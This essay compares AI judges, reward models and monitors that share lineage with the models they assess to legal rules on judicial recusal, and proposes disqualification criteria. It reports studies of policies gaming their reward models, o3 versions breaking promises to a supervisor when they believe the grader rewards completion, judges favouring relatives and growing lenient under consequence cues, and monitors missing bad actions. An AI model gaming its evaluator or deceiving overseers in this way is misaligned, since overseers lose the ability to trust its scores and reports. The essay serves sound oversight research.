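*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) provides a counterexample on lineage. A Llama 3.1 policy trained with POLAR-7B, a reward model from another lab, improved by an average of 9.0% across 20 benchmarks. But POLAR compares each answer with a reference answer, which may make up for the lack of a common origin. Neither study trained one policy with reward models that differ only in their base, as a proper replication would.

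Malik's results don't contradict Christian's, because the nine tests measured skills such as mathematics and following instructions. A policy could do well on all of them and still acquire its reward model's preference for freedom.

### Scores that stop measuring quality

A reward model becomes a worse measure of a policy as the policy trains on it, whether or not the two share a base model. Liu and colleagues showed this with a second evaluator, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which took no direct part in training the policies. They treated its scores as the standard of quality, fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them, and used these Qwen3 judges to train the policies. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the policies' scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall.

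When the researchers read the answers from policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, they found that one policy, a small Llama model, had learned a way of writing that gets high scores from AI judges without doing what the user asked. Reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b also gave these policies high scores. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

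Liu and colleagues avoided using a Qwen model as the standard "to prevent bias", since their training judges were Qwen models. But they had trained those judges on scores and reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, the outside evaluator. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. All three evaluators accepted the same trick, but because they were related, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked.

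### Models that try to please the grader

A policy may exploit its evaluator without representing it, because certain habits earned high scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested for a more worrying behavior, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader favors. By "grader" they mean a reward model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor in use. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

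The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because a model told in a prompt what the grader rewards might suspect a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The conflict matters because a model that is taught only about the grader might assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

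Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be honest, but this depended heavily on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. A test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern. In experiments on harmless coding style choices, the grader's preferences also became more influential during the run, while how the model resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

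The experiment covered one training run of one model family, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. The invented documents described a generic OpenAI grader, so the experiment doesn't show that a model learns what its particular reward model favors or treats related models differently. It still gives a reason to worry about a reward model that later assesses the same policy. If training has taught the policy to seek high scores from that evaluator, a high score may show only that the policy has learned what the evaluator rewards. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that such a policy may do well on alignment tests generally, so using an unrelated evaluator would not entirely remove the problem.

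### Training a model and certifying it

An evaluator used during training has to pick out the better of a policy's answers, and Malik's results suggest that a closely related model may do this well. But that evaluator's score provides little evidence for certifying the finished model if the policy has learned to raise the score over a million answers.

The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with a simple calculation. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training attempts produce a safe model, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If the developer keeps the test until the end, the chance that a model which passes is safe is:

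(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead trains models to pass, and unsafe ones can easily learn to do so, nearly every model passes and the chance stays at about 10%. After that training, passing the same test is almost no evidence that a model is safe.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a good test may also make more models safe. That is a fair point. If it raised the share of safe models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than with the 50% that the reserved test gave, even though passing would no longer mean anything. The post writes the general rule in terms of odds:

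odds of safe after passing = odds of safe before × (pass rate of safe models / pass rate of unsafe models)

The same rule shows the value of a second evaluator. After training, 60% of models are safe, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Passing a fresh test as good as the original multiplies those odds by 9, to 13.5 to 1, which is a 93% chance of being safe. But if the second evaluator shares the first one's blind spots, so that unsafe models pass it as easily as safe ones, the chance remains 60%. Liu's experiment came close to that situation.

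A reward model should not certify the policy it trained, even if the two are unrelated, just as the former prosecutor in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* should not have reviewed a case he had helped to bring. The case for separating training from certification therefore doesn't depend on proving that reward models score related models too highly. A close relative of the reward model is a doubtful replacement, because answers that wrongly earn high scores from one may also earn them from the other. Li and colleagues' work on preference leakage gives another reason to check the certifier's ties to whatever wrote the training data.

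Developers can use a related reward model for training and a different model for evaluation. *BiasReducer* (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess their answers to 100 reserved prompts. It did not use Claude's scores to adjust the reward model, choose between answers or train the policies.

Keeping a certifier separate gets harder when a model fails. In the forum post's example, only 18% of models pass the reserved test, so a developer would need between five and six attempts on average. If each attempt were an independent draw, discarding the failures would not weaken the test. But developers use the results of one attempt to plan the next, so the certifier gradually shapes the models it is supposed to check. According to the post, this should weaken a test far less than training on it directly would.

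## Which legal tie shared lineage resembles

A federal judge whose brother is a party must leave the case, even if the two haven't spoken for years, but a Protestant judge may decide a dispute between a Protestant and a Catholic. So it matters which legal tie shared lineage between models resembles. It has something in common with at least five, but none of them fits every relation between models.

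### Judging one's own cause

If the evaluator and the judged model have identical weights, the obvious comparison is the rule that nobody may judge their own cause. The comparison fits best when a model rates an action it has just taken, which is where Khullar and colleagues found the strongest leniency.

The legal rule assumes that judge and party are one person with one memory. But a copy of a model that reads the action in a new conversation has no record of having taken it. In Khullar's follow-up results, such copies showed little favouritism.

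But a new conversation doesn't remove the whole problem. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference both in blind rankings of medical answers and in simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, where judges moved their own work up by about 0.58 positions in a list of eight. A copy also shares all of the original's false beliefs. The analogy therefore holds for identical weights whenever a developer presents the verdict as an independent opinion, though more because the judge lacks independence than because it is self-interested.

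### A blood relative

Parent and sibling models can be compared to a judge's family, and some evidence supports the comparison. In Li and colleagues' experiments, judge models from the same series as the model that generated the training answers showed more bias than those from a different series. The law's family rule also depends on closeness and stops at the third degree. In *Liteky et al. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the general test for disqualification doesn't extend this limit. If a party is the judge's first cousin, a fourth-degree relative, that alone isn't a reasonable ground for doubting the judge's impartiality, so a challenger needs additional grounds.

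Courts can apply one rule to every family because they assume that close kinship affects most judges in roughly the same way. The effect of shared lineage varies more between model families. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also reports a mixed result. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored agents, built on several models, that explained how parts of a neural network work. On description quality, the Gemini agent led the GPT agent by 0.12 under the GPT judge and 0.09 under the Gemini judge, so neither judge favoured its own side. On accuracy, the Gemini agent led by 0.12 under the GPT judge and 0.23 under the Gemini judge, which is consistent with favouritism. The paper finds no consistent family advantage,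 but two judges are too few to settle much.

The kinship analogy is right to treat closer relatives with more suspicion. But the steps in a family tree of models differ too much in size for counting degrees of kinship to give a defensible cut-off. The analogy also doesn't justify disqualifying a sibling model without checking whether it is biased.

### Earlier work on the matter

A judge who worked on a dispute as a lawyer must withdraw from the case, and *Williams* applied a similar principle to a former prosecutor. Teacher models and reward models have a comparable history with the models they evaluate. A teacher model wrote the answers that the judged model learned from, so it partly grades its own writing when it evaluates that model. A reward model scored the judged model's answers throughout training.

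The teacher fits this analogy well. The reward model is harder to place, because *Liteky* seems to point the other way. In 1991 a Catholic priest named Bourgeois and others stood trial for vandalism at Fort Benning, a military base, where they had spilled human blood in a protest. The judge had already convicted Bourgeois over an earlier protest there in 1983. The defendants asked the judge to withdraw, saying that in the first trial he had been impatient and hostile, had interrupted a closing argument and had imposed an excessive sentence.

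All nine justices agreed that the judge could stay on the case. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a judge may come to think very badly of a defendant after hearing the evidence, and that forming such opinions is part of the work. Opinions formed in the current case or an earlier one disqualify a judge only if they show "deep-seated favoritism or antagonism that would make fair judgment impossible". Rulings alone almost never show this, and the usual remedy for a wrong ruling is an appeal. He added that it is normal for judges to rehear cases that a higher court sends back, and to try the same defendant more than once.

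Justice Kennedy and three others accepted the result but thought "impossible" was too strict a standard. They would have removed a judge whose hostility or other leaning was too strong for a fair-minded person to set aside. Kennedy cited an Oregon judge who announced before a retrial that he would make sure the plaintiff won again.

*Liteky* is a good guide when an evaluator's only tie to a model is having evaluated it before. A harsh score for last year's version of a model is no reason to stop a judge model from scoring this year's. Reading thousands of a model's transcripts gives an evaluator information it should have when judging that model.

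Like the judge in Bourgeois's case, a reward model has only evaluated, but its scores changed the model it was scoring. Training adjusts a policy at every step to score better, until its answers may exploit the reward model's particular mistakes. The judge's rulings did not alter Bourgeois in this way. The reward model itself need not have changed. Disqualification law concerns faults in the judge, so it has no category for a party fitted to the judge. Treating the reward model's scoring as earlier work rightly disqualifies it from certifying the policy, but the reason is that the policy was trained to satisfy it, which courts have never needed to consider.

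### A stake in the result

An AI evaluator owns no shares and draws no salary, so it has a stake in a verdict only if the verdict changes its own training or use. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 came close to this, since the judge was Mythos 5, the model that Mythos 5.1 was going to succeed. If that gave the judge any interest, it was presumably in a bad result for its successor, whereas a family tie would suggest a bias in the successor's favor.

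A clearer case arises if a developer has one model write answers and grade them, then uses the grades to reward the model for both tasks. An update can then raise the model's reward by making it a more generous grader as well as by improving its answers. The Ohio mayor in *Tumey* could have resisted the temptation of his $12, whereas the training algorithm would push the grader towards leniency.

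Outside such loops, there is little evidence that judge models protect their own interests. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question by telling three judges what their verdicts would mean for the judged model. The judges labelled 1,520 fixed responses safe or unsafe. Some instructions included a sentence stating one of three consequences: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or release to millions of users for high scores.

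The largest shift came from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on 150 subtly harmful answers:

| What the instructions said | Answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing about consequences | 33.1% |
| Low scores lead to retraining | 26.0% |
| Low scores lead to shutdown | 30.8% |
| High scores lead to release | 23.3% |

The threat of shutdown had the smallest effect, though it should have had the largest if the judge had been protecting the other model. The judge also became more lenient when the answers came from a model that millions of people might use, when a careful judge should have become stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest the cause is a trained habit of avoiding conflict. They didn't test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence, so part of the shift may come from changing the instructions at all. The consequences fell on the judged model, so the experiment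 doesn't show that a judge would skew its verdicts to save itself.

The largest stake usually belongs to the developer, which sells the judged model and also picks the judge. This resembles *Caperton*, where a company's chief executive helped elect a judge to the court that would hear the company's appeal. A rule against related judges would still let a developer try ten unrelated models and choose the most lenient.

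### A shared upbringing

Models from one family learned from much of the same text and tend to write in similar ways. People who grew up in the same community or religion also have much in common, and American courts refuse to presume that this makes them biased.

Judge Higginbotham (1974) gives the fullest explanation in *Commonwealth of Pa. v. Local U. 542, Int. U. of Op. Eng*. Twelve black plaintiffs had accused a construction union and two contractors' associations of racial discrimination. Higginbotham, who was black, was due to decide the case without a jury. The defendants objected to a speech he had given to a group of mostly black historians, including his use of "we", and asked him to withdraw. In the speech, he had criticised two Supreme Court decisions and argued that integration efforts should not rely on the federal courts alone.

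Higginbotham refused to step aside. The law required bias about a party, so a judge's background and associations were not enough, and his speech had mentioned neither the parties nor the dispute. He pointed out that Justice Frankfurter had helped to draft a law restricting court orders in labour disputes and later wrote a leading Supreme Court opinion interpreting it. White judges had always heard cases about race, so the defendants were asking for a stricter standard for black judges. The union's own lawyers had appeared before him hundreds of times, often for black sailors and dockworkers, apparently without worrying about his race.

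In a later case, litigants tried to have a shared characteristic treated as a personal interest. In 2010 Judge Vaughn Walker struck down Proposition 8, which had limited marriage in California to a man and a woman. After he retired, a newspaper reported that he had been in a same-sex relationship for ten years. The measure's supporters asked the court to cancel his ruling, arguing that he might want to marry and so stood to gain from it. They said they did not object to gay judges in general.

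Judge Ware (2011), in *Perry et al v. Schwarzenegger et al*, rejected the request. He reasoned that Walker could benefit only as other members of the public could, and that if this were enough to disqualify him, minority judges would have to leave most civil rights cases. A rule that depended on how much a judge wanted to marry would also require intrusive and unreliable questions. Ware quoted an earlier court's remark that no "thermometer" can measure the strength of a judge's religious belief. He also thought it unreasonable to presume that all people in same-sex relationships think alike.

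In an interview with KQED, the law professor Vik Amar asked what would have happened if Walker had said publicly that he wanted to marry. Ware's opinion partly answers this, because Ware wrote that courts can't interpret a judge's private and changing wishes even if he discloses them. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, since a public statement would be evidence of an interest, and Ware had relied heavily on the lack of such evidence.

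The tie between most related models most resembles a shared upbringing. But several of the courts' reasons for ignoring a judge's upbringing don't apply to models. Excluding a Qwen judge from a test of Qwen models doesn't treat any person as a second-class judge, and a model from another family can usually replace it. Models from one family also do make similar judgments to some extent, and researchers can measure how similar they are.

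One possible measure of this tie is how predictable each judge finds its own family's text, which Awuni and colleagues tested. The choice of measure matters, because they also used a program that compares the general meaning and style of texts, and its similarity scores did not predict which answers a judge would support.

One of the courts' reasons does apply to AI evaluators. Everyone shares some background with somebody, and all large language models share some training text. Kim and colleagues found that even models with different developers and designs often made the same mistakes. A rule against any shared background would therefore disqualify every evaluator.

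### Loyalty and familiarity

Rules about family ties assume that a judge cares what happens to a relative or could gain from it, and either way the judge must know who the relative is. If loyalty explained the bias in judge models, telling them which model wrote each text should make the bias stronger. When Ansari and colleagues did this, self-preference fell slightly, though the fall was statistically clear for only one judge, Claude Opus 5. In Li and colleagues' study, judges favoured their own student models without being able to identify them.

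Something like loyalty does appear in the small label effect that Chae and colleagues found, but most of the evidence points to familiarity.

The distinction affects which models a rule should cover. A judge biased by loyalty would favour models that carry its family's name, while a judge biased towards familiar text may also favour another company's model that was trained on outputs from the judge's family.

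Familiarity also makes it harder to say when a preference is improper. Scalia wrote in *Liteky* that partiality covers only improper favouritism. A juror who always votes for insurance companies is partial, unlike one who votes for whichever side the contract supports. A judge model may prefer its relative's answers partly because they are clearer, and that part of the preference would not be improper.

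### When appearances matter

Courts care about appearances because their rulings bind people who didn't choose the judge and may dislike the result. During a training run, no losing party needs to accept each score. If a related reward model trains a better policy than an unrelated one, a developer gains nothing by replacing it for appearances.

Appearances matter again once the developer publishes a safety report or a customer relies on a leaderboard, because readers of the report can't rerun the evaluation, much as the public can't see into a judge's mind. But the legal test doesn't give every suspicion the same weight, and Ware notes that press demands and straw polls can't settle whether a judge should withdraw. A well-informed observer of an AI evaluator would want to see how it performed in tests for bias. Good results might make a related evaluator acceptable, and an untested evaluator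 could cause concern even if it were unrelated.

### Testing instead of presuming

The law presumes bias largely because nobody can examine a judge's motives or hear the case again without the tie. Researchers can do something close to this with a model, and they can repeat the experiment until chance is an unlikely explanation. A standard formula gives the number of matched comparisons required:

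comparisons ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

Here d is the size of the bias, measured in standard deviations of the differences between judges. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real bias. Detecting a bias of 0.3 takes about 117 comparisons, close to the 119 that Ansari and colleagues calculated. A bias of 0.1 takes about 1,050, and a bias of 0.05 about 4,200. A developer can run that many comparisons on a judge model, although no court could ask a judge to decide that many matched cases.

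There is a strong argument against presuming bias from lineage alone. If a test can show whether a particular judge favours related models, disqualifying judges regardless of the result will exclude some fair ones for no benefit.

The argument is weaker for monitors, because known bad actions are scarce. Suppose an unrelated monitor misses 10% of them and a related one misses 12%. Detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 5,100 bad actions per monitor if each were tested on a separate set. Testing both on the same actions would take fewer, but probably still more than the 40 examples used in the cheating test from the study of trained observers.

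Testing also works badly for a reward model. Even if it scores a fixed set of answers fairly, the policy will later move towards whatever answers the reward model overrates, and the test may not have included any of them.

A more general objection is that tests may not predict behaviour in use, because models often notice when they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 often showed signs of this in Anthropic's audit. It was the model being judged, but Gupta's experiment shows that judges also respond to cues about their situation. A judge could pass a test with neutral instructions and then be more lenient in use, where the instructions mention a product launch. Its reasoning might not reveal the reason for this leniency. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of the DeepSeek judge's chains of thought for references to the consequences, including paraphrases, and found none.

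The objection is most serious for deliberate favouritism, which a model could hide once it recognised the test. A bias from familiarity is harder to hide, because to correct for it in a blind test, the judge would have to recognise its relatives' answers, which Li's judges couldn't do even for their own students. Developers can also make a test hard to recognise by using real cases and the same instructions the evaluator gets at work. The objection is therefore a reason to test under realistic conditions and to repeat the test when the instructions or the task change, but it doesn't justify going back to a presumption that no evidence can overcome.

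### The closest tie for each relation

| Relation | Closest legal tie | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same conversation | One's own cause | The model is rating an action it has just taken |
| Same weights, new conversation | One's own cause, if the verdict is supposed to be independent | The copy has all the original's blind spots |
| The judge's answers trained the model | Earlier work on the matter | The judge is partly grading its own writing |
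| The reward model's scores trained the policy | Earlier work on the matter | The policy has adapted to the reward model's mistakes |
| The evaluator only scored earlier versions | A judge who hears a second case (*Liteky*) | Its opinions come from doing its job |
| Parent, sibling or same series | Shared upbringing | The models have similar styles and make similar mistakes |
| Same developer only | Shared upbringing, usually weaker | Names are a poor guide to how much training the models share |
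| The verdict affects the evaluator's own rewards | A stake in the result | Training makes leniency pay |

Legal rules are least useful for parent and sibling models. The family rule would disqualify them all, even those that show no favouritism. The rule about shared background would let them all stay, but it rests partly on the belief that nobody can measure how a background affects a judge. A reasonable rule would treat these models with suspicion, and closer relatives with more, but let good tests overcome it.

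## Proposed criteria for disqualifying a related evaluator

The criteria below are an original proposal that no court, regulator or AI company has adopted, although most are adapted from legal rules. Like section 455 of the U.S. Code, they combine a short list of ties that automatically disqualify an evaluator with a more flexible test for weaker ties.

1. Automatic disqualification. An evaluator may not give a verdict that certifies, ranks or releases a model, or that approves a risky action, if:
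   - it has the same weights as the judged model;
   - it gives the verdict inside the conversation that produced the action;
   - it helped to train the judged model, by writing training data or scoring the model's attempts; or
   - the developer will change or replace the evaluator according to the verdict.
2. Presumed bias. An evaluator may not give these verdicts if either model descends directly from the other, if they share a base model or if they belong to the same series, unless tests clear it. To clear it, the upper 95% limit of its same-family lift, measured on the same kind of task, must be too small to change the verdict.
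3. Disclosure only. If the models come from the same developer but different series, or merely make similar mistakes, the evaluator may stay, but whoever publishes the verdict must disclose the connection.
4. Exemptions. The criteria don't cover scores that serve only to train a model and certify nothing, or answers that a program checks mechanically.

Developers should list risky actions in advance, such as deleting data, changing who can access a system or adding code to a live product.

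A disqualified evaluator loses the power to decide but can still give advice. A model may point out faults in its own code, and a disqualified monitor may raise an alarm, but nobody may treat the lack of an alarm as approval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which examines how judge models fail in self-improving agents, recommends a similar demotion "from oracle to advisor".

The criteria don't all have equally good support:

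| Rule | Closest legal source | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Nobody may judge their own cause | Mixed evidence and caution |
| Same conversation | Nobody may judge their own cause | Clear evidence, but from older models |
| Wrote training data | Earlier work on the matter | Clear evidence, but from few models |
| Scored training attempts | Earlier work on the matter | Some evidence and caution |
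| Changed or replaced according to the verdict | Financial interest | Caution |
| Direct descent, shared base or same series | Family ties and the general test | Evidence of a bias that varies in size |
| Same developer or similar mistakes | Shared background | Limited evidence that the bias is small |
| Exemption for training signals | None | A few training experiments |
| Exemption for mechanical checks | None | Good evidence |

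### Ties that need no test

A model that certifies itself is much like a judge who is a party to the case. Ansari and colleagues found that all eight of their AI judges overrated their own answers. Two Qwen judges did so even though they ranked most competitors above themselves, so a simple count of wins would have missed their bias.

Each judge needs its own test for bias toward related models, because judges differ in how they score their relatives. On medical questions, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general strictness, but scored its relative GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points lower than the panel did. A small Gemma judge overrated two larger Gemma models by 5.8 and 8.5 points, compared with 10.9 points for itself.

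Some copies of a model would probably pass such a test. Roytburg and colleagues' control removed about half of the earlier findings of self-preference, and copies showed little favouritism when they read an action in a new conversation. As a precaution, the proposal excludes them anyway, much as a court would remove a judge who owns a single share in one of the parties. A copy repeats the original's mistakes, and the developer can usually substitute at least a sibling model.

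The ban on judging work in the conversation that produced it has better support. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 became much worse at telling its good patches from its bad ones when it rated them in the conversation where it wrote them. Newer models may not have this weakness, but developers can follow the rule with little effort by starting a new conversation.

The rule about training data rests on Li and colleagues' finding that judges often strongly favoured student models trained on the judges' own answers. They found no safe amount of such data, and text from popular models is all over the internet, so a strict reading would disqualify almost every well-known evaluator. The criterion can instead follow the U.S. Code's rule on financial interests, which combines actual knowledge with a duty to stay informed. A training-data tie should count if the developer deliberately trained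 on the evaluator's answers or would have discovered their use by checking its own records, but stray text from the web should not count.

There is less evidence that a model used only for scoring favours the model it helped to train. The better reason to disqualify the scorer is that the trained model may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

The rule about changing or replacing the evaluator is a precaution, except where training rewards a model for its own leniency. Gupta and colleagues told their judges what would happen to the judged model, but never put the judges' own future at stake. Nobody has shown that a model would skew a verdict to avoid retirement, so new evidence could overturn this part of the automatic rule more easily than any other.

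### How a relative can pass

The proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a closely related evaluator. This is usually the developer, which has the models and transcripts needed for a test. Courts, by contrast, presume that a judge is honest.

The law already ignores some interests that are too small to matter. A customer of a mutual insurance company has an ownership interest in it, but the U.S. Code treats this as a financial interest only if the case could substantially affect its value. The test for a related evaluator similarly asks whether its bias could change the result:

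corrected win rate = win rate from the related judge − upper limit of the lift

Awuni and colleagues estimated an average same-family lift of 0.067, with an upper limit of 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. Suppose a model wins 54% of its comparisons with unrelated models when a related evaluator judges them. Subtracting 8.4 points leaves 45.6%, so the model may have lost, and another evaluator has to judge the comparisons. If the model wins 70%, the same subtraction leaves 61.6%, and the related evaluator's verdict can stand.

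It would be better to use each judge's own limit than the average for all four:

| Judge | Lift | Upper limit | A win must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.034 | 0.060 | 56.0% |
| Qwen | 0.076 | 0.102 | 60.2% |
| Yi | 0.076 | 0.103 | 60.3% |
| Gemma | 0.084 | 0.111 | 61.1% |
| Average of all four | 0.067 | 0.084 | 58.4% |

A 60% win rate would pass under the average limit, but with Gemma as the judge, the corrected figure would be only 48.9%. These limits also shouldn't be reused for other judges or tasks. Awuni and colleagues didn't test proprietary judges, code or mathematics, and when they repeated the work with smaller judges on fewer prompts, Gemma's upper limit rose to 0.166.

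The burden of proof often matters, because it decides the outcome for wins between 55.3% and 58.4%. If a challenger had to prove bias, the relevant figure would be the lower limit of the average lift, 0.053, and any win above 55.3% would stand. Under the presumption, a win has to exceed 58.4%.

An untested evaluator has no upper limit, so it stays disqualified. A small test won't help it much, even if it is perfectly fair. Suppose the measured lift is exactly zero, and the differences between the related judge and the outside judges have a standard deviation of 0.5 points per comparison, where a win is worth one point:

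upper limit = 1.96 × 0.5 / √(number of comparisons)

With 100 comparisons, the upper limit is 9.8 percentage points, so the 54% win still fails. With 1,000, the limit falls to 3.1 points, and subtracting it leaves a win at 50.9%. A developer that wants to use a related evaluator that is fair therefore has a reason to test it on enough comparisons.

The win rate also has sampling error. A 70% win rate over 100 comparisons has a margin of about 9 points, so the low end is still 52.6% after the correction for lift. Over 40 comparisons the margin is about 14 points, and the verdict fails because the low end falls below 50%.

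The calculation tests for favouritism, so it applies when the related judge puts its relative ahead. If the judge puts its relative behind, the lower limit matters instead, because a judge that is unusually harsh on its family could have turned a narrow win into a loss.

### What counts as the same kind of task

A judge that passes on one task may fail on another. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by 2.94 places when it ranked replies to doctors' questions, but by only 0.89 on average when it ranked simulated consultations with patients. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates customer complaints, all four judges favoured their own families, but GPT-5 showed much less of this bias than Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek. Yet in Pombal's code test, GPT-5 had the highest family ratio of any judge. The two studies use different measures, but a good result on complaints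 would be a poor reason to let GPT-5 approve a related model's code.

The test doesn't have to match the subject in every detail. Across 30 medical specialties, the average self-preference in Ansari's study ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and the differences between specialties could easily have arisen by chance. On that evidence, a developer could test a judge on a mixture of medical questions and then use it for cardiology. The developer should run a new test after changing the judge's instructions or the format, for example from single answers to conversations.

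The developer should also fix the method of analysis before seeing the results. The largest lift in Awuni's 72 analyses was almost six times the smallest, so a developer who chose the method afterwards could pick one that gave a convenient result. The developer must also handle contradictory verdicts the same way when calculating the lift and the win rate, because counting them as ties moves both closer to showing no preference.

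A clearance test should repeat some items, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same item, and this inconsistency could be mistaken for a preference for related models. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a study of how to test models for particular applications, reports that one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even though it was set to choose its most probable output every time.

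Measuring the lift can reveal errors that a judge shares with its relative, which looking for a motive would miss. If a judge passes its relative's wrong answers because both hold the same false belief, and outside judges catch the mistakes, the lift will rise just as it would from favouritism. The developer still needs human reviewers or known answers to find errors that the outside judges also share.

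Li's results also suggest extending the presumption to relatives of a model's teacher. If GPT-4o wrote a model's training answers, GPT-4 Turbo should have to pass the test before judging that model, regardless of which company developed it.

### Missed actions instead of wins

A monitor has no win rate, so the developer should compare the bad actions it misses with those an unrelated monitor misses when both read the same actions and flag the same number of safe ones.

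*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) explains that this matching is necessary because any monitor catches more by flagging more. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking monitors for evidence noticeably reduced their misses on safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms. Without matched thresholds, a related monitor could look fair merely because it was set to flag more.

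Suppose a developer's safety plan tolerates missing 12% of bad actions. On 400 known bad actions, an unrelated monitor misses 32, or 8%, and a related one misses 40, or 10%. Both miss the same 20 actions, so the unrelated monitor alone misses another 12 and the related monitor alone another 20:

extra misses = (20 − 12) / 400 = 2%

standard error ≈ √(20 + 12) / 400 ≈ 1.4%

upper limit ≈ 2% + 1.96 × 1.4% ≈ 4.8%

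If we treat the unrelated monitor's 8% miss rate as exact, the related monitor could be missing as many as 12.8% of bad actions, so it fails. With 1,600 bad actions and the same proportions, the upper limit on its extra misses falls to 3.4 percentage points, for a total of 11.4%, so it passes. The monitor is no better in the second case, but the larger sample gives the developer enough evidence to rely on it.

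Most developers won't have 1,600 known bad actions, especially for serious misconduct. They can create some by instructing an agent to misbehave, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, though instructed misconduct may be easier or harder to spot than misconduct an agent commits on its own. If the developer can't collect enough cases, the related monitor stays disqualified from approving risky actions. That could exclude a good monitor, but the alternative is to trust an insufficiently tested one where mistakes do the most damage.

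### Weak ties and exemptions

A shared developer alone doesn't justify disqualification, because the judges in Li's study showed little bias toward models from a different series by the same developer. Current models might show more. Disqualifying an evaluator for making mistakes similar to those of the model it judges would be even less workable, because capable models from different companies often make similar mistakes.

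Disclosure is still useful because it tells outsiders which evaluators to check. If someone proves that an evaluator's bias could have changed the verdict, that evaluator should be disqualified, whatever its lineage. This rule follows the first ground for disqualification in the U.S. Code, personal bias, which a challenger has to prove.

The exemption for training signals departs from the law. Section 455 defines a "proceeding" to include pretrial work and every other stage of a case, so a disqualified judge can't handle the early stages and withdraw before the verdict. The criteria exempt training because closely related reward models may be better at it, as Malik and colleagues found with a single policy.

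*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* raises a serious objection to this exemption. An evaluator that is occasionally wrong can be useful, but if it has final authority over thousands of rounds of optimisation, the optimiser will find and exploit its mistakes. This is a good reason to check training signals carefully and limit their authority, but not to exclude relatives in particular, because an optimiser can exploit an unrelated evaluator as well.

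Mechanical checks are exempt because a program that compares two numbers has no related models to favour. Anthropic calls grading by code the fastest and most reliable method in its guide for developers, and *Beyond Leaderboards* uses judge models only for criteria that a program can't compute. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics.

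But the program has to do the checking itself, since Pombal's judges still showed favouritism when they had to predict the test results. The exemption also shouldn't cover tests that a related model wrote. If the model's code doesn't allow for apostrophes in customers' names, its tests may omit that case too, and running them would then miss the fault.

### A leaderboard

Suppose a leaderboard uses a Qwen judge and several entrants are Qwen models. The judge must not rank a model that has the same weights or was trained on the judge's answers. It may rank the other Qwen models only if it passes the test.

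A related evaluator will rarely pass when the competing models have close scores. Awuni and colleagues report that the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 percentage points, while the upper limit on their Qwen judge's lift was 10.2. On the assumptions used earlier, even a judge with no measured lift would need about 8,100 comparisons to bring its limit below 1.09 points.

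The choice of judges affects many results. When Awuni and colleagues used a panel in which one judge came from the same model family as one candidate, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

The Qwen judge could still compare a Llama model with a Gemma model, if neither is tied to it in some other way. But then different entrants would have different judges. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders when comparing models' outputs. The simplest solution is to replace the Qwen judge for the entire leaderboard.

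### A release assessment

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 used its predecessor, Mythos 5, as the judge. Under the proposal, Mythos 5 could not certify the new model if it had written or scored any of Mythos 5.1's training data. Anthropic should be able to check this in its records. Mythos 5 would also be disqualified if Anthropic planned to replace it with Mythos 5.1 after a good result. Otherwise the presumption would apply, because the two models belong to the same series.

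Whether a judge passes would depend on what Anthropic wanted to claim. The leniency towards relatives in *CAREBench* was too small to change the general order of the models. A judge that lenient could be good enough to rank models but too lenient to decide whether one of them is safe.

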